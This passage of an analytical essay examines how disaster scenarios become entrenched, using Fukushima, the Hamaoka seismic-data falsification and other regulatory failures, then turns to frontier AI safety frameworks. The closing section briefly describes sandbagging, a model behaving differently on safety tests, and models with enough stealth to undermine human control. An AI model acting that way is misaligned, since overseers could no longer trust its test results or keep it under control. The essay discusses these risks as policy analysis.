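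TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 that they had to use the 2002 assessment. In the spring of 2008 a subsidiary ran the numbers and reported a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The engineers began to study a breakwater offshore and a seawall on the site. Their superiors reacted differently. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the department, later told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to build for it. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, told government investigators that what academics thought possible was not firm enough to design for. (Yoshida was running the plant when the wave came.)

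On 31 July 2008 the engineers presented their work to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. A breakwater would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment and would keep the design height unchanged until the society answered. Makoto Takao, who managed the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that a large wave was possible, because he knew of no technical grounds for overturning the assessment. Another manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time".

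The C rating gave some grounds for requesting more research, but doing nothing in the meantime is harder to defend. Watertight doors or batteries on higher ground would have cost far less than a breakwater. In 2009 management also rejected the engineers' proposal for a cross-departmental team to study countermeasures. That February, Yoshida had mentioned to TEPCO's chairman and president that some people thought a 14-metre tsunami was possible. NISA did not receive the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

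Four days before that meeting, staff of the earthquake headquarters had met with the power companies, including TEPCO, about a revision of the long-term assessment. The companies wanted a say in how the revision would describe the Jogan earthquake. The Seismological Society of Japan's *日本の原子力発電と地球科学* (2015) includes a paper on the assessment's background and problems.

### What NISA and the companies needed from each other

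NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was promoting nuclear power. Its officials had careers in that ministry and much less technical knowledge than the engineers they supervised. The Investigation Commission traced the agency's capture to this lack of expertise. NISA regularly asked the companies what they intended before it introduced a rule, and the companies negotiated through a lobbying body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

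The clearest example concerns a *station blackout*, the loss of all the alternating current that runs a plant's main equipment. When other countries tightened their rules, Japanese officials discussed doing the same. NISA told the companies that they need not consider a blackout, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report explaining why they need not. NISA failed to respond to several requests for the evidence, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

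NISA had already decided and wanted reasons that only the companies had the knowledge to supply, so this does not look like a company overpowering a reluctant official. The companies could then point to the agency's decision as proof that they were complying. Okuyama recounts that a privately funded inquiry made the same point in February 2012. Because private firms carried out a national policy, the inquiry argued, they could always answer that they had kept to the government's standards.

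NISA tolerated long delays in the earthquake checks. The plant was originally designed for ground acceleration of 265 gal (gravity is 980 gal). In March 2008 TEPCO raised the figure to 600 gal in an interim report on one reactor, which covered the reactor building and only seven of many other important safety items. NISA accepted the report in 2009. Final reports were due that June, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone them to January 2016, more than nine years after NISA had asked for the checks. By then TEPCO had learned that the plant needed many reinforcements, but it had added none to the three oldest reactors when the earthquake struck. NISA knew that work was needed and left the timing to the company. It also did not publish or record its instructions to reconsider the tsunami assumptions, so outsiders could not see that it had raised the matter.

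Admitting a larger hazard would have hurt both the regulator and the industry. A reactor that failed a new standard might have to shut down for reinforcement, and TEPCO already knew what a shutdown cost, since an earthquake in 2007 had stopped all seven reactors at its largest plant. A new standard would also have helped people who were suing to close reactors. In a 1992 ruling on a plant at Ikata, Japan's Supreme Court had told judges to assess past safety reviews by current scientific knowledge, so a company that accepted a new finding gave its opponents evidence.

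Officials also had to consider what they had already told the public. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a second government body, began in 2006 to bring its emergency guidelines up to international standards. Its members worried that residents who had often heard that nuclear power was safe would ask why they now needed more protection, and that this would increase opposition to a plan to burn plutonium fuel. They were still reviewing the guidelines when the accident happened. If NISA had required a greater design height for tsunamis, it too would have had to explain why it had accepted about 6 metres since 2002.

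TEPCO relied on probability estimates only when they suited it. It cited a low calculated probability as a reason not to build tsunami defences, but also argued that probability methods were too uncertain to base a safety assessment on. Either argument can be reasonable alone, but using both allowed TEPCO to dismiss any evidence that would have required it to act.

### Capture, or honest doubt?

The Investigation Commission called all this a typical example of regulatory capture. The other inquiries that Okuyama surveys were also harsh, but they mostly criticised other failings. The cabinet's own committee criticised TEPCO's divided workforce and poor sharing of information. America's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations wanted a more questioning attitude, and the US National Research Council pointed to a weak safety culture. In 2014 the Atomic Energy Society of Japan wrote that TEPCO could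 not complain about the criticism that it had postponed necessary measures. In June 2012 TEPCO's own investigation report held that its employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. That claim is hard to reconcile with a calculation the company had commissioned four years earlier. A second TEPCO team later published a franker account, but only after overcoming fierce opposition inside the company.

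Co-dependence seems a better description than "capture" of the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, since influence ran in both directions and each side used the other as cover. "Capture" fits the blackout episode and the lobbying well, but it fits less well with the commission's remark that TEPCO obeyed and relied on METI's bureaucrats. A company that has captured its regulator doesn't usually wait for instructions. The chairman's preface also blames Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority, but those habits don't explain why Tohoku Electric, working in the same country under the same agency, had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea. That plant shut down safely.

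The science was unsettled, which is the best defence of TEPCO and NISA. A government disaster council declined in 2006 to plan for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and specialists were divided. The 2011 earthquake also broke a far larger area of the fault than the one in the 2002 assessment and released many times more energy, so the 15.7-metre estimate was close to the real water level partly by luck. But the owner of the Tokai plant, further down the coast, faced the same uncertainty and had begun raising the wall around its seawater pumps before 2011. Although unfinished, the work saved enough of the pumps to keep emergency power running.

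Fukushima easily passes the test of available evidence. At TEPCO, Muto clearly had both the estimate and the authority to act on it. NISA had the 2002 assessment, the Jogan question and the findings on flooding, but it got the figure that connected them too late for it to matter. As for dependence, doubt about the science could justify the request for a study in 2008, but it cannot explain why NISA asked companies to write the reasons for its own decision, or why it let a safety deadline slip by six and a half years. Those two actions are the strongest evidence of entrenchment.

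### What the courts decided

Three sets of cases reached the higher courts, and their outcomes look contradictory until one sees that the judges were answering different questions.

Residents sued TEPCO and the state. TEPCO had to pay because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for damage without proof of fault, but the claim against the state required proof that officials had wrongly failed to use their powers. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected that claim by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against the tsunami in the 2002 assessment, the company would probably have built a seawall sized for that wave. Because the actual tsunami was much bigger and came from a different direction, the majority concluded that the plant would probably have flooded anyway. It decided the case on causation and did not rule on whether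 officials should have foreseen a tsunami. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that proper regulation would also have required watertight buildings.

TEPCO's shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay it about 13.3 trillion yen. The court found the 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige them to act. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025 because it did not think the executives had grounds to see the danger as sufficiently urgent.

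In the criminal case, prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three executives in 2019: Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court made those of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025. Katsumata had died the year before. The trial judges held that only a shutdown was certain to have prevented the accident in time, and considered whether the evidence was strong enough to impose a duty to shut down.

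Evidence can be too weak to convict an executive for keeping a plant running and still strong enough to justify waterproofing the generators, or at least a prompt answer from the regulator. The rulings settle civil and criminal liability, and they give good reason to doubt that a seawall alone would have saved the plant. But none of the judges had to decide whether NISA was independent enough to weigh the evidence fairly.

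### The new regulator and the Hamaoka data

In 2012 the Diet abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened that September. It is under the environment ministry instead of METI. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the law restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The NRA can also apply new standards to old plants, so operators can no longer treat upgrades as voluntary. The Investigation Commission had asked for somewhat more, including that the Diet itself make the final choice of commissioners. Still, in November 2024 the NRA rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

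The case of the Hamaoka nuclear plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, tested a different kind of independence. The plant is in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. On 29 September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA judged the plant's design earthquake broadly valid, according to minutes published by the local prefecture (静岡県, 2024). 新华社's *報告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026) puts that earthquake's ground acceleration at 1,200 gal.

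Chubu had rigged the calculation. It told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as representative. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. A mild wave stands out in a fair sample of 20, but anyone who can run many simulations and discard most of them can choose 19 others mild enough to bring the average close to it. A reviewer who sees only the final 20 can't tell that they were selected this way.

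A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices such as false explanations and concealment. Records were too incomplete to judge the other 17. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), the committee found that the falsification had begun by 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review. Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned, though the president said the company would apply again.

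So far this is a case of a company deceiving its regulator rather than colluding with it. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the NRA investigated for months after a whistleblower's tip and suspended the review in December 2025. Its staff have since reportedly put the case in the most serious of four categories, and Japanese media expect a penalty before the end of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*. NISA probably would not have done the same.

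But the NRA needed the whistleblower. *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), in しんぶん赤旗, reports that the authority ran no calculations of its own during the review. The newspaper belongs to the Japanese Communist Party and was covering questions from a party member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, so its emphasis is partisan, but the exchange took place in a public committee. Tatsumi cited the lawyers' report as evidence that Chubu's staff had feared an independent calculation by the NRA most, and that one would have prevented some of the misconduct. On 24 November 2026 the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, declined to introduce such a check. He said the authority was considering a rule that companies must keep important data traceable.

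J-CAST ニュース's *中部電力の地震データ不正問題 「過剰な審査」「技術者の倫理喪失」と対立か、波紋広がる* (2026) reports that the lawyers questioned how far a safety review should go and rejected the view that the affair was misconduct or tampering, which puzzled the NRA. Their objection to the label seems inconsistent with their own findings, though a nine-year review with no clear end may well have added to the pressure on staff.

Nobody outside the company can yet say confidently how far the design earthquake was understated. Yamanaka told the Diet of a report that the shaking had been underestimated by 10 to 20%. Tatsumi replied that this figure described one case and was neither the average nor the maximum. The NRA then weakened its position by sending Tatsumi charts that an employee had redrawn with AI to make a blurred image clearer. In one version, the vertical axis had changed from velocity to acceleration and the curves had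 a different shape, according to しんぶん赤旗's *公文書をＡＩで改変* (2026). Yamanaka apologised on 3 December.

The 2012 reforms dealt with the regulator's place in government and its staff's careers. They did much less about its need for the company's data. AI evaluators likewise need a developer's data when they test its models. Yamanaka's traceability rule could expose discarded simulations at modest cost, provided the company logs every run honestly. A cross-check would require the NRA to employ more specialists and would lengthen reviews that companies already find too slow, but it could also catch falsified logs.

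## What the five cases share and how some regimes changed course

Japan's reforms after Fukushima removed one cause of entrenchment but left another in place, so the table compares all five cases by mechanism. "Strong" means the mechanism clearly helped preserve the founding scenario, "partial" means it played a smaller or less certain part, and "absent" means there is no sign of it in the record.

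| Case | Co-dependence | Reuse in measures and exercises | Named-threat funding | Outlier evidence set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's pandemic plans | Partial: officials set their advisers' questions | Strong: Cygnus rehearsed only influenza | Absent: no fund reserved for influenza | Strong: nobody took charge of Exercise Alice's actions |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Partial: companies lobbied the Congress that funded their regulator | Strong: scenario and equations fixed in a rule | Absent: capital can absorb any kind of loss | Partial: regulator left newer loans out of the model |
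| US medical stockpile | Strong: one main buyer, one licensed supplier | Partial: staff reused the 2016 review | Strong: BioShield paid only for listed threats | Partial: natural outbreaks changed purchases little |
| Three Mile Island | Partial: manufacturer judged training it had helped deliver | Partial: simulator could not reproduce the leak | Absent: no money tied to the large pipe break | Strong: engineers' memos never reached operators |
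| Fukushima | Strong: regulator needed the companies' data and reasons | Partial: 2009 update reused the 2002 method | Absent: no money tied to one size of wave | Strong: TEPCO put off acting on the 15.7-metre estimate |

These marks are judgements, and several could be one step higher or lower. For example, Britain's health department was not regulating an industry, so its relationship with its advisers fits co-dependence only loosely. Named-threat funding appears only in the stockpile case, so a founding scenario can become entrenched without it. The other three mechanisms appear to some degree in every case, but all five cases are failures.

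### How the mechanisms feed one another

Money to prepare for one threat pays for factories, laboratories and specialists' careers. These specialists come to know more about the threat than anyone else, so officials ask them to write the scenarios and design the tests. Institutions that have prepared for those scenarios pass the tests, and officials cite the results when they ask for next year's money.

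None of the five cases contains the whole loop. Anthrax purchases left the US government with a single licensed supplier. Officials then kept their recommended quantities steady, partly for the supplier's sake, but the supplier did not design the government's tests. In Japan, power companies helped shape the method for estimating tsunamis, and TEPCO then used the results to defend its existing design.

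American planning for nuclear war comes closer to a full loop. In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden describes how the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing led it to become very good at predicting damage from nuclear blast, but not from the fires that would follow. Experts outside the military also knew more about blast than fire, which reinforced the imbalance. Planners nearly added fire damage in the early 1990s, then decided against it. The loop is hard to criticise from inside partly because it produced real skill.

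### What a passed exercise can show

A minister who sees a good exercise result has learned something, but usually less than it seems. Suppose there are 1,000 local health departments, of which 500 are unprepared, 400 are ready for influenza only, and 100 are ready for many kinds of pandemic. All of them take part in an influenza exercise. An unprepared department has a 20% chance of passing, and a department of either other kind has a 90% chance. (The numbers are invented.)

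Bayes' rule gives the odds that a department which passed is ready for many pandemics and not just for influenza:

P(many | pass) / P(influenza only | pass) = [P(many) / P(influenza only)] × [P(pass | many) / P(pass | influenza only)]

= (100 / 400) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 1/4

Both kinds of department would pass the exercise, so a pass does not help the minister tell them apart, and the odds remain one to four.

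| Kind of department | At the start | Passed the influenza exercise | Also passed a coronavirus exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Ready for influenza only | 400 | 360 | 72 |
| Ready for many pandemics | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Share ready for many | 10% | 16% | 47% |

The influenza exercise still has value. A department that passes has an 82% chance of being ready for influenza, up from 50%. Its chance of being ready for many pandemics also rises, from 10% to 16%, but only because the exercise screens out unprepared departments. Passing repeatedly can never raise that figure above 20%.

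If the minister adds a coronavirus exercise, broadly prepared departments pass it 80% of the time, influenza-only departments 20% and unprepared ones 10%. A pass is four times as likely from a broadly prepared department as from an influenza-only one, so it raises the odds that a department is broadly prepared rather than influenza-only from 1 to 4 to even. A failure lowers them to 1 to 16. The minister therefore learns more about general readiness from one exercise on a different scenario than from any number of repeats of the first. The advantage fades if organisers use the same coronavirus every year, because departments will train for it.

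Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their test in 24 consecutive quarters, but OFHEO used the same equations each time, so the later passes added little to the first. The Cygnus report, by contrast, found that Britain was not ready even for influenza. Hancock nevertheless told Hallett's inquiry that he found it reassuring to hear about the exercise and the follow-up board officials had set up, though the exercise's result should have worried him.

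### Frames, fantasy documents, drift and capture

Four theories offer to explain why institutions behave this way, and they differ most on what the people inside knew.

Eden argues that the right question never came up. She attributes this to an *organisational frame*, an organisation's settled approach to which problems it should solve and what a solution looks like. Eden (2006) explains in *Response to My Critics* that an organisation's history and goals determine which specialists it hires, and that their knowledge becomes part of its routines. She considered whether officers had avoided the subject of fire because it was too horrible or because the public might object, and found no sign of either. She also recalls a briefing on the nuclear war plan at which someone asked how many people it would kill. The briefer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

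If Eden is right, an entrenched regime should be expert in its founding scenario and ignorant of others, even if everyone acted in good faith. Three Mile Island fits this well, because engineers had studied the large pipe break for years but had barely considered what operators might do during a small leak. Britain's scientific committees fit too, since officials asked them mainly about influenza. Fukushima fits badly, because TEPCO's own engineers had calculated the larger wave, so the company was not ignorant of it.

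Eden acknowledges a weakness in her evidence. She accepted the view of two physicists, Theodore Postol and Harold Brode, that fire from large weapons near cities would usually spread damage further than blast, and that planners could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage. Other researchers thought such fires were unpredictable. If they were right, leaving fire out was defensible. In a hostile review of *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today*, a critic who had studied weapons effects since 1980 accuses Eden and Postol of seeing a conspiracy. This seems unfair, because Eden's theory doesn't require anyone to conspire.

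Clarke thinks organisations often write plans mainly to reassure outsiders. He calls these plans "fantasy documents", a phrase he thought of while studying the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. His main example in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* is the Alaskan oil industry's plan. For every 4,000 barrels spilled, the industry expected skimmers to collect 1,000 and crews to recover another 1,500 from the shore, or about 63% in all. Clarke would call 20% a success, and says nobody had ever achieved even that in open water. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water to a huge one, and regulators approved the plan without demanding realistic tests.

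Clarke's theory predicts that a plan will collapse on first use, and that the people who approved it will never have checked whether it could work. The national SARS plan that British officials cited for eleven years, and that Hallett could not find, fits this almost exactly. The 2011 influenza strategy fits less well, because planners had worked out in some detail what it would require. The theory explains little about the US stockpile, which contained real vaccine. Guillén notes, drawing on Clarke's book, that such documents emerge from conflict among companies, regulators, courts and protest groups, so they need not be one organisation's deception.

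The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which almost everybody knew about the danger. Hot gas had been damaging the O-rings, rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, for years before the *Challenger* was lost in 1986. Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules but found them following NASA's procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. Sometimes a clean flight followed a damaged one, so they thought they had fixed the fault. At other times the damage looked like a freak event, or happened so often that it seemed normal. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the *normalisation of deviance*.

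This theory predicts a long, open record of a known fault that people tolerate more and more because nothing terrible happens. The corrosion at Davis-Besse in 2002 fits closely, but the five main cases fit less well. At Three Mile Island, for example, the warnings got lost before anyone could grow used to them. Vaughan's related idea of *structural secrecy* fits these cases better. It means that an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people in charge of oversight, even when nobody conceals anything. NASA's senior reviewers depended on project engineers for their analysis, much as Japan's regulator depended on TEPCO. The investigators of the shuttle *Columbia*'s break-up in 2003 reached conclusions very like Vaughan's, but she was on their staff, so their report is not independent support for her theory.

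Capture theory explains a policy by who stood to gain from it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that many of his successors diagnose capture too readily. Every regulation benefits somebody, they point out, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. A rule may also last because of inertia, public support or a political system that makes change difficult. They ask anyone alleging capture to define the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to help cause it.

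Most of the five cases do not meet that standard. Nobody has shown that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped OFHEO from updating its model, although the economist Gary Becker called their regulation a disastrous example of capture. Emergent's profits from anthrax vaccine do not prove capture either. Fukushima comes closest because the power companies' lobbying is documented, but the companies and their regulators influenced each other.

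Moss and Carpenter suspect that most capture is weak, leaving regulation less useful than it should be but still better than none. That probably describes Japan before 2011. The strength of capture also affects the remedy, since a weakly captured agency is worth repairing.

### Money, uncertainty and the best bet

In each case, officials may simply have lacked money. In August 2017 Hammond warned the national security adviser that the health department was short of resources for pandemic work, and that this was the main risk to the programme. Scarcity explains delays well, but officials short of money should still take the cheap steps, and in all five cases a fairly cheap one went undone. Nobody asked a British committee about a pandemic coronavirus, refitted OFHEO's equations, bought a modest reserve of masks, sent new instructions to reactor operators or installed watertight doors at Fukushima.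 However, staff time was scarce too, and officials needed some of it to identify even the cheap steps.

Real uncertainty is a better defence of the mild housing scenario and of TEPCO's request for more research. But planners who are unsure would normally consider a range of outcomes and take some precautions against the worse ones. British officials did nearly the reverse when they responded to their expert committee's uncertainty with a worst case of 200 deaths.

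The argument that the founding scenario was the best bet is harder to dismiss. Influenza was the most likely cause of a severe pandemic, and somebody really had used anthrax. But the best bet deserves the first share of the budget, not all of it. A 2018 briefing note for Hancock put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year. Suppose a pandemic from some other virus was just as deadly but only a tenth as likely, which gives 2,250 deaths a year. The official scenario for a non-influenza outbreak would have produced only 200 a year even if it had happened annually. A planner could therefore rank influenza first by a wide margin and still find the official non-influenza scenario far too small.

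These ordinary explanations account for much of why each scenario came first and why work ran late. They explain less well why institutions never ran low-cost checks on the scenario, and the case for entrenchment is strongest there.

### Repairs that lasted and repairs that faded

Reformers have most often tried to fix co-dependence, usually by creating an independent body. This can fail, as it did at NASA. After the *Challenger* accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they were checking. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers, and every safe flight made the cuts look reasonable. The *Columbia* investigators found the same dependence 17 years after *Challenger*. Vaughan cautions that this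 comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody can count the mistakes the earlier reforms prevented.

Britain has been cautious about this kind of repair. Hallett called an independent statutory body for emergency planning the most important of her ten recommendations. Markson (2025) reports in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that the government agreed independent advice was essential but put off deciding how to provide it. The government also promised more use of red teams without saying that their members would come from outside government. Ministers argued, correctly, that they must remain responsible for policy and spending, but an advisory body would not have taken that responsibility away. Hallett replied in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) that ministers seemed to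 have accepted most of her recommendations, "or at least the approach underpinning them".

The obvious way to fix repetitive exercises is to vary the scenario. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which carried out the first external review of Britain's main risk assessment, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The government has since based Exercise Pegasus on an unfamiliar virus and promised to give alternative scenarios more prominence, but it has kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities. The Federal Reserve addresses the same problem with its yearly scenarios.

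Funding tied to named threats has changed least. If legislators removed BioShield's restriction, they would give up some control over spending, and drug companies would lose part of the guarantee that attracted them.

The useful reform has been to make somebody responsible for outlier evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this in 1979 when it put Michelson in charge of studying events at working plants. After *Columbia*, NASA set up a centre to re-examine recurring faults that engineers had already judged harmless. Vaughan asks what power its staff would have to overturn such judgements, and a reviewer without that power may produce only more reports.

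Some of the largest changes of course followed a disaster at home. Taiwan suffered badly from SARS, and in 2020 it could identify and quarantine people exposed to Covid-19 within days. Britain had access to the same lessons. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, warned against assuming that another SARS outbreak would be unlikely or controllable. He called for more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. Exercise Shipshape, held that June, also pointed to contact tracing and quarantine. But SARS barely affected Britain, and attention to the warnings faded.

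This suggests that direct experience changes plans more reliably than reports do, although Taiwan also differed from Britain in its border controls and much else. But a shock can also replace one scenario with another without changing any of the mechanisms that preserved the first. The 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, helped create the next entrenched scenario.

### Four signs to look for before a disaster

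Birkland notes that it is hard to test whether an institution has learned anything from an extreme event. The mechanisms are easier to check because they leave traces in ordinary records. Each sign below shows that a mechanism is present, but that alone does not prove entrenchment.

One way to check for co-dependence is to count how many of the overseer's last ten major approvals relied on a test or calculation by its own staff. A count at or near zero is a warning sign, because it means the overseer has to trust the company in any dispute about the facts. Japan's new regulator would have shown this sign at Hamaoka long before the whistleblower came forward. A second check is whether the overseer would lose income by refusing an approval.

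If none of an institution's last five exercises or tests went beyond what its official risk assessment assumed, in kind or in size, that is a sign that it is reusing a scenario. Exercise Alice would not count as going beyond the assessment, even though it involved a coronavirus, because its 50 cases fell within the existing worst case.

A sign of named-threat funding is that officials could move only a very small share of this year's budget to an unlisted threat without a new law, or that they have moved only a very small share in practice. Both figures matter because the law left officials fairly free to decide how to spend the US stockpile's annual budget, but replacement orders for anthrax products used up much of it.

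An institution can check how it handles outlier evidence by taking a sample of reports that contradict its scenario and tracing each to the last person who handled it. A report with no owner, deadline or written decision is a warning sign, but a reasoned rejection is acceptable. Anyone who had tried this at Babcock & Wilcox in early 1979 would have found Dunn's proposal still held up by an unanswered question that a manager had asked the previous August.

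## The named risks in AI safety frameworks, laws and public mandates

*Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing disaster plans called *safety frameworks* in 2023. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The developers had no AI catastrophe to study, so they imagined some, and each company settled on a short list. Legislators have since put similar lists into law, and any founding scenarios for AI would be on these lists.

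### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff then work out what a model would need to be able to do to cause such harm. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to make a known weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment.

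OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before release and may then order slower checks, such as expert trials or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. At Critical, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

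OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and this fixed date makes it easier to see small increases add up. Suppose each new model makes an attack 15% easier than the previous model did (an invented figure). No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the attack is about twice as easy (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Staff who compared each model only with the last would miss the doubling, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

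Another provision allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a competitor had released a similar one. The provision is narrower than that, because OpenAI must find that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions. The reasoning is fair, since one company's safeguards achieve little if the same capability is available elsewhere, but the required protection can fall when a competitor behaves badly.

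### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. It also had a process for identifying unknown risks, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Sixteen months later, the list had three risks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

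A risk must meet five criteria to get onto the 2025 list. It must be *plausible*, with an identifiable path from the capability to the harm, and *severe* by the definition above. It must be *measurable*, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

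Because a danger must meet all five criteria to be listed, each criterion adds a chance that assessors will leave out a real one by mistake. If they had a 90% chance of correctly passing a real danger on each criterion, and their mistakes were independent, they would list it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 90% is invented for illustration, and real mistakes would probably overlap, which would raise the 59%.

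The case for requiring risks to be "measurable" is that managers can't act on a threshold nobody can test. But this makes the list depend on how advanced the science of testing is. OpenAI took nuclear risks off the tracked list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It also pointed out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which is a better reason for demoting the risk because it bears on how likely the harm is.

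OpenAI put nuclear risks in a holding group it calls Research Categories, along with long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than in real use. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for all five, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews them periodically. Some categories already come with requirements. If a model seems to be sandbagging, for example, staff must find a test that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high score.

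OpenAI keeps a written record of uncertain risks and assigns a named group to examine them. This is a better way to handle ignorance than that of the British officials who wrote down a figure of 200 deaths when their advisers could not estimate the impact of a new disease. But OpenAI has set no date by which a risk must either move up to the tracked list or be dropped, so a risk that stays hard to measure could remain uncategorized indefinitely.

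OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The company argued that many of the dangers of persuasion need society-wide solutions and that it did not fit the criteria, but did not say which criterion it failed. The last one is a likely candidate, since influence on voters usually builds up slowly. OpenAI now relies on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on watching for misuse after release.

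### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). Its first list, of May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Two well-informed companies assessed much the same risk in the same year and reached opposite conclusions, so the evidence alone can't have determined either list.

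The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory and the research behind it as nascent, so the company is willing to list a danger before it can measure it well. The other entries are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and machine-learning research together with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company has also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One applies when a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that staff cannot rule out that it will undermine human control.

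Google DeepMind reviews its Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year and can change the risks it covers as well as the thresholds. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers AI that helps a well-funded team develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the fourth covers the automation of research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or persuasion. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises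 most and deals with other concerns elsewhere, including in its usage rules.

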